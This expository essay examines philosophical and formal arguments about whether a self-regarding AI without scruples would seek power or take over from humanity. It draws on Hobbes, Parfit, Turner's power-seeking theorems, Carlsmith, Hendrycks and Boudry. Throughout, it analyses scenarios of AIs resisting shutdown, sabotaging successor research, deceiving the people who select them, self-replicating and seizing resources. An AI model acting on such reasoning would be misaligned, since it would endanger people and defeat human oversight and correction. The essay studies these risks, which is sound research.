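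Nearly everyone wants to go on living, but hardly anyone tries to conquer the world. Thornley and MacAskill think this is probably in large part because people are averse to risking what they have. Another reason is that almost nobody would succeed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that ordinary human instincts for self-preservation could be a serious danger in an agent with superhuman abilities. Such an agent need not be greedier or more fearful than a person to attempt a takeover, because the same wish to survive can support a different choice when the chance of success, *p*, is 0.95 instead of almost zero.

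### Hobbes on gain, safety and reputation

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes made a similar distinction in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he named three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, "diffidence" (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. The AI in the first row of the table attacks for gain, and the one in the third row attacks for safety. Satiable preferences remove most of the motive to attack for gain but leave the motive to attack for safety.

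Hobbes also explained why people with modest wants may come to seek more. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would be content within modest bounds, but they would not survive long by only defending themselves against such neighbours, so they have to expand too. A satiable AI could be in the same position if it shared the world with a rival that always wanted more.

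Bostrom extended this to an AI that cared only about what happened on its home planet. It could still use resources from the rest of the universe to build stronger defences, and if those resources became easy enough to obtain, it might keep building indefinitely even though each new layer added very little protection. An agent whose other wants are limited can therefore still satisfy the APPETITE premise if it fears for its safety. But this reasoning works only while further defences reduce the danger enough to be worth building. If the main danger is that alarmed humans will attack, seizing their resources to build defences could make the AI less safe.

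Hobbes thought people were roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest could kill the strongest by secret plotting or by joining with others. This assumption fits humans and an AI while humans can still shut it down, but much less well once they cannot.

Reputation is the least likely of the three motives in an AI, because a wish to survive does not imply a wish for respect. If an AI did want to rank above humans, no division of resources could satisfy both sides, since only one can rank higher. But concern for reputation can also help keep the peace. Hendrycks argues that in a world of many powerful AIs, one that got rid of humans because they had become weak would show other AIs that they could not rely on it, and would endorse a rule that stronger AIs could later apply to it. He concedes that concern for reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent. It also has no force if there is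 only one powerful AI, or if the others regard humans as a special case.

### What would a selfish AI be selfish about?

The value of *q* depends on what the AI would regard as its own death. A person who fears dying knows roughly what that involves. But engineers can pause an AI, copy it, run a thousand copies at once and delete most of them, so an AI's self-interest could cover several different things.

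Each running copy might care only about itself. A copy may last no longer than a single task, so *q* would be close to one every day. Each copy would then have a strong motive to resist but little time to do so. Hendrycks adds that an AI with such a narrow view of itself might treat a move to another server as death and its own duplicates as rivals, which would make a conspiracy among the copies less likely.

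An AI could instead identify with its weights, the trained numbers that all its copies have in common. It would then lose nothing when a task ended. It would fear the deletion of the weights, but developers could relieve much of that fear by promising to store them. However, millions of copies would share an interest, which would make it easier for them to act together. Thornley and MacAskill show that if every copy values payments to the others as much as payments to itself, people can keep the peace with all of them by paying a single copy ten cents a day. People would have to pay every copy if each cared only about its own income.

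The philosopher Derek Parfit gave reasons to doubt that any of these boundaries is correct. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of someone's brain into two different bodies, so that two people wake up with the same memories and character. The original person cannot be both of them. But it would be strange to call this outcome as bad as death, since both people have everything worth having in ordinary survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, through things like memory, intention and character. This connection comes in degrees and can hold with more than one future person.

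For an AI, the equivalent of Parfit's surgery is copying a file. But his conclusion is about what an agent has reason to care about, and an AI might still care only about the copy that is now running, just as some people would refuse to step into a perfect teleporter. Reasoning well about how to achieve its goals would not by itself correct that preference.

### Why a selfish AI might refuse to build a successor

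A paperclip maximiser would build a more capable successor with the same goal, much as Omohundro expected capable AIs to improve themselves. But a selfish AI would first have to decide whether the successor would still be the same AI.

Suppose that the AI now has welfare of 1, and that a successor would replace it and have welfare of 2. If the AI counts the successor as only 30% itself, it values the successor's welfare at 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than the 1 it has now, so it refuses. It would agree only if it counted the successor as more than half itself. Some selfless AIs would hesitate too because, like human developers, they could not be sure that a more capable system would pursue their goals.

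An AI that refused to build anything better than itself could be either less or more dangerous to humans. It might remain too weak to take over, which would undermine the SUPERIORITY premise. But its developers would probably keep building successors without its help. The AI would then see each new model as a threat to its existence, and it might sabotage the research or attack while it still could.

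Hendrycks predicts that an AI with a broader view of itself would welcome upgrades that preserved its memories and character but strongly resist ones that overwrote them. That resistance would be a problem because developers are most likely to change an AI's character when they have found something wrong with it, which is when correcting it matters most.

### Eigenism: could human welfare be part of an AI's own interest?

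Hendrycks uses Parfit's idea of degrees to argue that an AI's self-interest could include people. On his theory, an agent with the pattern *u* (its memories, values, relationships and so on) values an outcome by the sum

*S*ᵤ = Σ *c*ᵤ(*i*) · *w*(*i*).

Here *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of individual *i*, who may be a human, an animal or an AI. The factor *c*ᵤ(*i*) is the agent's connectedness to *i*, the share of the agent's pattern that *i* carries. An egoist has a connectedness of one to itself and zero to everyone else, while a utilitarian has a connectedness of one to everyone. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie in between.

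He measures connectedness with a method from game theory that gives an individual less credit for information that many others also carry. In the simplest version, the pattern consists of independent pieces of information. An individual's credit for each piece it carries is the size of the piece divided by the number of individuals who carry it. The individual's connectedness is the sum of these credits divided by the size of the whole pattern.

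For example, suppose an AI's pattern contains 100 units of information: 60 of general knowledge that a million other models have, 30 of private memories, and 10 of a history that it shares with one person. The AI gets 30 units for its memories, five for its half of the shared history and almost nothing for the general knowledge, so its connectedness to itself is 0.35. The person gets the other five units of shared history, so the AI's connectedness to the person is 0.05. The AI therefore gives the person's wellbeing one seventh of the weight it gives its own. If another thousand AIs received the shared history, its connectedness to the person would fall to about 0.0001.

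This is why Hendrycks regards privacy and personalisation as safety measures. He thinks a single model that serves hundreds of millions of people in much the same way would have no strong tie to any of them and would lose nothing of itself by destroying them. He would prefer many AIs, each with a long private history with particular people. An attack on humanity would then harm something many of these AIs counted as part of themselves, which would give them a reason to defend their human partners.

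The theory also gives an AI less to fear. Hendrycks compares redundant copies of an AI to the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, a play that would be lost only if all of them were shredded. An AI that saw itself this way would have little reason to resist an ordinary shutdown. It would resist only the loss of everything that carried its pattern and changes that destroyed its character.

### Objections to stretching the self

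An AI that valued human welfare as part of its own good would not be indifferent to it, and so would not be psychopathic in the sense used here. Eigenism gives no reason to expect good behaviour from an AI that cares only about itself, and caring only about oneself is as coherent as any wider concern.

Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AIs will naturally come to care about connected wellbeing. As early signs, he cites studies in which more capable models had more coherent preferences, showed more affinity for systems with similar traits, and acted to protect other models from shutdown. These findings are weak evidence that an AI would care about humans. They suggest concern for other AIs, which might make matters worse for people if human and AI interests conflicted.

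The weights may also be too small to protect anyone. In the example above, if a takeover raised the AI's own wellbeing from 1 to 2 and reduced its human partner's from 1 to 0, the AI would gain 0.35 from the first change and lose 0.05 from the second. It would attack, for the same reason that the agent in the Bit Universe stripped a human region it cared about only slightly. More friends would not solve the problem, because the connectedness values in Hendrycks's measure add up to one. An AI that divided its whole pattern equally among eight billion people would give each a weight of about one part in eight billion. Humanity's safety would therefore depend on whether AIs with different human partners could restrain one another.

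Shared information is also a poor measure of affection. A prisoner and a jailer, or a blackmailer and a victim, may share twenty years of history that nobody else knows. By Hendrycks's formula they would be closely connected, and each should want the other to flourish. He accepts that there may be better measures, and asks whether connectedness should cover all information or only psychological contents. Limiting it to psychological contents would not exclude the jailer, whose memories of the prisoner are as psychological as a friend's. The measure would have to distinguish good relationships from bad ones, which means assuming concern for others instead of deriving it.

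Hendrycks acknowledges that Parfit used the idea that what matters in survival comes in degrees for a different purpose, to undermine egoism and support utilitarianism. If the boundary of the self matters less than people suppose, one could extend self-interest to others or give self-interest less weight. The second response does not require any shared history with the people whose welfare is at stake, but it leads to the impartial view that Hendrycks fears would permit humanity's replacement.

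Even an AI that cared deeply about people might not leave them in control. Hendrycks models the relationship on that of a parent and infant, in which a more intelligent being willingly reorganises its life around a weaker one. But parents decide where the infant lives, what it eats and when it sleeps, and this is acceptable largely because the child grows up. An AI that cared for humanity in this way could keep people alive, healthy and happy while permanently making every important decision for them.

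## Does wanting resources mean taking them at any cost to humans?

Resources can be useful to an agent without being worth what it would have to do to get them. An AI might want the land and power stations that people use but not take them, because it had scruples, expected to fail or already had enough. A psychopathic AI has no scruples by definition, but it could still hold back for either of the other two reasons.

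### Useful, wanted, and wanted at any price

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on AI risk tend to treat as one. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

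Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows why the first claim does not establish the second. The third claim is stronger still, since most people pursue money to some extent but hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find ruling the world unappealing.

His main target is an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It has six premises about the period up to 2070:

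- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act as agents.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Systems that behave as their designers intend will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- This problem will grow until it disempowers humanity completely.
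- That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith first put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5%, and later at more than 10%.

He supports the fourth premise by arguing that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". As an early example, he cites two teams of AI agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The agents earned rewards only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps because these helped them win. This is a good example of Goal Pursuit but poor evidence for the catastrophic version, because the agents had no other values that could have made them hesitate.

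Misalignment alone does not show that an AI would take resources at any cost to humans, either. Thorstad points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. The argument works only if the AI gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or has another goal strong enough to outweigh it.

### Turner's theorem

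Several researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each.

In their simplest example, the agent starts at a junction with three exits and cannot return once it leaves. One exit leads to permanent shutdown. Another leads to a room on the left with two spots. The agent can stay in one of them, but to use the other it has to keep moving back and forth between the two. The third exit leads to a room on the right, where the agent can stay in either of two spots.

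Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets whatever reward that state gives, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room it can pick the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. In the left-hand room the average is 7/12 for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward.

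In symbols, let *R* be a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the one before, and let *V\**(*s*) be the highest total reward, weighted in this way, that it can get starting from state *s*. Then

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it cannot influence. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, so that power does not grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

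This number depends on which goals go into the average. If the only possible goal were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore make a claim about "most" reward functions that does not depend on choosing an average. They take any reward function and relabel the states, keeping the same list of rewards but changing which state gets which. They say most reward functions favour going right over going left if, for every starting list of rewards, at least as many relabellings favour right as left.

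The theorem applies when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with some conditions on how the states connect. Most reward functions then favour the action with more options. The proof pairs each reward function that favours the left-hand room with one that favours the right-hand room, by swapping the rewards of matching spots in the two rooms. No two reward functions get the same partner, so those favouring the left-hand room can never outnumber those favouring the right.

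A related result concerns shutdown, which is usually only one of many states where a patient agent could stay for ever. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour staying alive over dying at once, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual scoring. Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately Pac-Man's best option.

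### Does relabelling say anything about a real agent?

In Thorstad's example, an agent at the junction wants to be shut down. It gets a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 for each spot on the left, 1 for each spot on the right and nothing for the junction or the two doorways. The table shows what happens when the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for one other state.

| Rewards | Shutdown | Left, can stay | Left, cannot stay | Right, first spot | Right, second spot | Best choice |
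|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Shut down |
| Shutdown swapped with a spot on the right | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Go right |
| Shutdown swapped with a spot on the left | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Go left |

There are 1,680 ways to arrange these rewards over the eight states. For a patient agent, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them, or 19%. This agrees with Turner and Tadepalli's proof that, in this environment, at least three quarters of the relabellings of any reward function make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The original paper had proved this for at least half.

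But the agent in the first row acts on its own rewards, and it shuts itself down. The other 1,679 arrangements don't affect it. Thorstad calls this the motivational inertness of relabelling. He thinks the theorem could matter only if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements, for example after slightly different training.

He doubts that this is generally true. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who would rather rob her, but that does not mean he nearly became that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to swap the numbers that produce a criminal, but it does not make him any more likely to commit a crime.

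Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some relabellings may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their result is most relevant to a designer who has got an AI's values wrong and has no idea in which direction. Such a designer has some reason to expect the AI to avoid shutdown, but training errors are not random relabellings, since the training affects how likely each error is.

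### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad objects that the argument involves *premise shifting*, because the theorem supports a different claim from the one the argument needs. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people could not stop it, but this does not show that it would try in the first place. An AI that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in the sense Turner and colleagues use. They conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

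Another of his objections is about *threat durability*, meaning whether the danger would survive an easy fix. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states and all rewards are random and independent, there is at least a 96% chance that the agent's best option is there. Most agents would therefore go and count sheep, by the same reasoning used to conclude that most would avoid shutdown.

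Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the threat has a simple solution. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it undermines the original argument. If 96 ways of counting sheep matter no more than one, then shutdown being only one state among many is little reason to think an agent would avoid it.

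### Biases that fall short of predictions

In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow (2023) asks what anyone could predict about a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. Like Thorstad, he thinks a useful thing may not be worth pursuing. For example, Gallow will not try to make a billion dollars, because he values his time more and would probably fail.

Gallow proves that an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. When there are more than two options, or decisions come in sequence, he finds that the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep its present desires, and acts that lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

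A bias towards more choices can even endanger the agent. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stop and live or play a round of Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Since playing leads to more choices, an agent with random desires is biased towards playing. Even if an agent is biased towards harming people, the bias may be weak. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

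Other philosophers doubt the thesis for different reasons. Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, one of Gallow's biases would disappear. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version of the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of two leading accounts supports a dangerous version.

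A reader of Gallow's draft raised a good objection to his use of the equal-odds result. Two complete plans can each be equally likely to beat the other even though nearly all the best plans start with the same step. Suppose an agent has ten moves along a line, each one step left or right, but can spend the first move building a machine that makes the other nine a hundred times as long. Half of all agents want to go as far right as possible, and the other half as far left. "Build the machine, then always go right" beats "always go right" for only half of them. Yet every agent builds the machine, because it lets them go 900 steps in the direction they want instead of ten.

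This result depends on the agents wanting as much as possible of something. If they valued every end point at random, their favourite would be slightly more likely not to need the machine, since only ten of the 21 possible end points require it. Gallow's desires are random in this way, but an AI that fits the APPETITE premise wants as much as possible of something. The objection therefore supports the view that such an AI would want better technology and more resources. But building the machine harms nobody, so the example doesn't show what an agent would do if getting the machine harmed people.

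Some defenders accept the limits of this kind of reasoning. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that humans' power to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goals are. But in response to Gallow, it concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

### The attraction of near-absolute power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he measures an agent's power by which outcomes it can bring about and with what probabilities. If one position offers everything that another does and a little more in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility and does not value all outcomes equally will choose the better position and accept at least a small risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power come close to offering this advantage.

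Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict how agents will choose between every pair. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to avoid it in A but has a 92% chance of avoiding it in B. An agent that wants only one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it in A and a 25% chance in B. We therefore can't tell which position an agent will prefer without knowing what it wants.

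The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of getting such power. It predicts much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope to come close to absolute power and trying is risky.

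Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without seeking power, and for cases where seeking it has very serious downsides. This fits the satiable AI described earlier, for which absolute power would hardly be worth a risk. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends will each go along with anyone's suggestion for a pizza, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and will not give way.

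### Carlsmith's reply

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. An AI may have some incentive to seek power but not enough reason to do it. He now compares the AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how likely the plan is to succeed, how much the AI wants the power, how much it minds failing, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and how satisfied it would be without seizing power.

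Apart from the dislike of what it would have to do, these factors were already in the earlier condition for taking over. If *C* is the cost of that dislike, the AI goes ahead only if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* > *D*.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. Suppose that living on the run with the money would be worth 10 to her, failing would be worth −5, and her ordinary job is worth 4. Suppose also that lying and stealing would trouble her enough to subtract 7 from either outcome of the theft. She then stays honest even if she is certain to succeed, because 10 − 7 is 3, which is less than the 4 she gets from her job. Thorstad takes the same position on robbing banks.

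If she has no scruples, *C* is zero and she steals whenever her chance of success is above 60%. At the even odds in Carlsmith's example, she keeps her job, because the attempt is worth only 2.5. Even if success were certain, she would keep a job worth more than 10 to her. Removing her scruples makes theft possible, but whether she steals still depends on her chances and her salary.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover makes most sense for an AI with a decisive advantage, which could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly has to consider failure, and with so many routes available, it can probably find one that its scruples allow. It only has to prefer ruling the world to its best alternative, so a weak form of convergence is enough. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have this advantage, especially if AI progress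 were very fast. He does not think this is obvious, because slightly less capable AIs would already exist, and people could use them to protect computer systems and monitor the new one.

### What happens if the AI has no scruples?

A psychopathic AI has no scruples, whether or not it has a decisive advantage, so Thorstad's bank example is a weak objection in its case. So is a comparison by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who point out that states seek power without wiping out all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people in other states. A psychopathic AI would need another reason for restraint, such as fear of retaliation.

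Thorstad largely grants the point about indifferent agents. In an earlier version of his paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he agrees that AIs with no concern for humanity would not treat it well, and compares their treatment of humans to the way he grinds coffee beans every morning. But he objects that the argument was supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including ones that care about people.

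The psychopathic version lacks that generality. It doesn't depend on Turner's theorem to show that the AI would avoid shutdown, because an agent that values its own survival as an end already has a reason to. It also doesn't matter how many relabelled agents would behave differently, because this AI's goals are part of the premise. But most of what the theorems were meant to establish is now an assumption about the AI's character. Anyone using the argument as a forecast has to show that people are likely to build an AI with that character.

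Evidence that AIs understand morality does not show that they will act on it. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. A psychopathic AI could give the same answer, because it can understand moral reasons without being moved by them. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks for an argument that AIs will lack moral motivation to such an extreme degree.

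An AI with randomly chosen desires would rarely care about people the way people care about one another, but it would also rarely be selfish, so random goals alone would not make it psychopathic. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, implies only that a psychopathic AI is possible. The likelihood of one depends on what designers aim for and how training goes wrong, and none of these theorems models training.

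The argument is easier to defend in one respect, because it can hold even if most AIs are not psychopathic. Suppose one advanced AI in fifty is psychopathic, and that a psychopathic AI would attempt a takeover 90% of the time. Any single advanced AI then has a 1.8% chance of attempting one. If there are fifty advanced AIs and their characters are independent, the chance that at least one makes an attempt is about 60%. The other AIs could help people resist, so the attempt might still fail unless the psychopathic AI was the first to gain a decisive advantage.

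## Where would self-regard in an AI come from?

Writers on AI have proposed natural selection among AI systems, training that rewards success at long tasks, imitation of human text, and deliberate design as sources of self-regard. Depending on the source, an AI might care about the copy that is now running, care about its lineage (the series of models that descend from it), or only behave as though it cared about either. Under the SELF-REGARD premise, the AI also cares about nobody else, and a source that explains its self-interest may not explain this indifference.

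### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Three years before proposing Eigenism, Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would breed selfish AIs even if nobody wanted them. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which don't require genes or living things. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

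Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. They vary because armies, companies and private users adapt them to different purposes. Later models resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods, and copy what works for their rivals. Some models spread faster because more people adopt them.

Hendrycks relies on commercial and military competition to explain which traits will spread, because the conditions alone do not determine this. Firms that let capable AIs make decisions will tend to beat firms that have people check everything, and states face similar pressure from other states. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. A firm will also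 find it harder to switch off an AI that runs its daily operations than one it can easily do without. Hendrycks expects deception, power-seeking and self-preservation to spread this way.

Even a small advantage can make a rule common if it lasts. Suppose 1% of AIs follow the looser rule and leave 5% more copies per generation than the rest. They will make up half the population after about 94 generations. That would take nearly 24 years at four generations a year, but only about three months at one a day.

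Hendrycks doubts that the several biological processes that lead animals to help one another would protect humans from AIs. Reciprocity requires both sides to have something to offer. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and AIs would have far more information in common with one another than with people. Competition between groups favours cooperative groups, but a group of AIs might do better without humans. An AI might also discover moral truths by reasoning, but this would protect people only if those truths were good for humans and the AI chose to act on them.

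### Selfish behaviour without a selfish agent

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. His examples include the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke doesn't plan this, and by the same standard an AI that automates people's jobs can be selfish towards them even if it has no concept of a human.

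Selection could fill the market with AIs that are hard to switch off, even if none of them valued its own existence. It might then favour real self-regard, because an agent that wanted to survive could find ways to do so that no earlier model had found by chance. But Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee this further step.

Selection would also favour the lineage over the individual copy. A worker bee dies when it stings an intruder, but its relatives survive and carry many of the same genes. Hendrycks accepts that selfishness, as he defines it, need not involve individual self-preservation. An AI like this would closely resemble the one described earlier that identified with its weights, but it would also want its line of models to continue.

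### Boudry and Friederich on domesticated dogs

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, whereas people choose which AIs to develop, release and copy. Dogs also vary and pass on their traits, but people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient. A dog that attacks people may be the best fighter, but its owners will probably kill it or keep it from breeding. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans will keep this kind of control at least initially, because they will decide which AIs get computing resources.

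In the example of the looser rule, developers could cancel the 5% advantage by finding and withdrawing 5% of the offending AIs in each generation, and these AIs would slowly become rarer. If developers caught only 4%, the AIs would still spread, but would take about 580 generations to reach half the population. A trait spreads only if its advantage is stronger than human selection against it.

Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. Domestication may also be incomplete. In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay for general readers, Boudry (2025) points out that even after thousands of years of breeding, cattle and sheep still kick and struggle when distressed. Breeders never fully removed the survival instinct these animals inherited from their wild ancestors. AIs have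 no wild ancestors, so they may have no such instinct for developers to remove.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argued that competition constrains what people select, so a developer who chooses the most profitable AI is in effect carrying out natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make products safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. They give nuclear power as a similar example.

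Plane crashes and reactor accidents are hard to hide, which gave these industries an advantage that AI developers may lack. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness in particular. Ignorance alone would not make a selfish trait spread, but it would make a commercially advantageous one harder to remove.

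### What breeders can miss

People who control selection can still get traits they did not ask for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 AI agents arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. In one market, they earned money for any answer, right or wrong, and paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose instructions were altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions.

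Accuracy in this market fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that skipped the working spent less. In another market, which fined agents for wrong answers but let them write for free, accuracy rose to 94%. When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy did not fall. The agents never learned the market's rules or their own results, so they could not have planned these changes. Pilgrim and colleagues think the agents that spent little and gave useless answers resemble Hendrycks's selfish AIs, although none pursued its own interests. The experiment shows that selection for one trait can damage another, but it does not show that selection creates a wish to survive. A customer who checked the answers would have noticed the drop in accuracy.

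In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because evaluators will see only the outward behaviour of complex AIs and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a dangerous dog that its breeder fails to notice can hurt a few people, whereas a fault in an AI model may be present in every copy.

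An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to an argument from selection alone. But an AI could acquire its first selfish motive through training or imitation, then keep it by deceiving the people doing the selecting.

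### What Boudry and Friederich concede

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", or copy themselves without human supervision. If such AIs competed for computing power and money over many generations, the two philosophers would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. A rogue developer might set up such competition deliberately, or AIs might escape through human error. Boudry thinks people could even breed a "psychopathic and genocidal form of superintelligence" this way.

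Müller and colleagues think the conditions for this are already appearing. They cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. For copying to become evolution, the copies must also have heritable differences that affect how well they spread. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

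Boudry and Friederich also suggest that a superintelligence outside human control would plan its own evolution. This would make blind selection less important, but it would not necessarily make the AI less selfish, since an AI that already cared about its lineage would design successors that also cared about that lineage.

### When selection rewards helping people

People may be able to make helpfulness an advantage for AIs even without full control over which ones reproduce. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AIs that sometimes need human help to recover. Copies in the same lineage may share weights and data centres, so one failure can stop them all. In the model, each copy either helps humans, which slows its own spread, or devotes everything to spreading. If people preferentially restore the helpful copies after a failure, having such copies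 helps protect the lineage from dying out.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose that in a normal year a self-directed copy leaves three copies and a helpful one leaves two. One year in five, on average, a failure destroys the self-directed copies, while people restore each helpful one. If *h* is the share of helpful copies, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

0.8 ln(3 − *h*) + 0.2 ln *h*.

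This is highest when *h* is 0.6, so selection favours a lineage in which 60% of copies help people.

Now suppose some self-directed copies also recover, because they can repair themselves or because people mistake them for helpful ones. If 20% of them recover, the best share of helpful copies drops to 40%. Once about 43% recover, selection favours no helpfulness.

Lo and Zhao's own model likewise requires that people judge AIs accurately enough and that AIs remain sufficiently dependent on people. Both conditions can fail over time. AIs may learn to restore themselves, and people may stop making the effort to tell good AIs from bad ones, since even those who make no effort benefit from well-behaved AIs. Selection can also favour some helpfulness but too little for humanity to survive. The AIs in the model don't care about people or even about themselves, and their helpfulness persists only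 because selection favours it.

### Is the wish to dominate a product of evolution?

A more general objection is that being intelligent does not make a system want power or survival. Boudry quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who argues that AIs never had to evolve a survival instinct, so in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled". In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who jokes that women are an advanced form of intelligence that did not evolve into "ruthless conquistadors". Boudry adds that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and resist attempts to change their goals. This weakens the joke as an objection, because the psychopathic AI needs self-regard but not a love of conquest.

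*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains why living things have such drives. An organism dies unless it keeps taking in energy and rebuilding itself. Evolution has therefore given organisms internal signals that steer them away from danger, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A language model does not maintain itself this way, because data centre staff keep the power on. Developers and users select it for usefulness, so Heylighen expects it to be submissive and eager to please.

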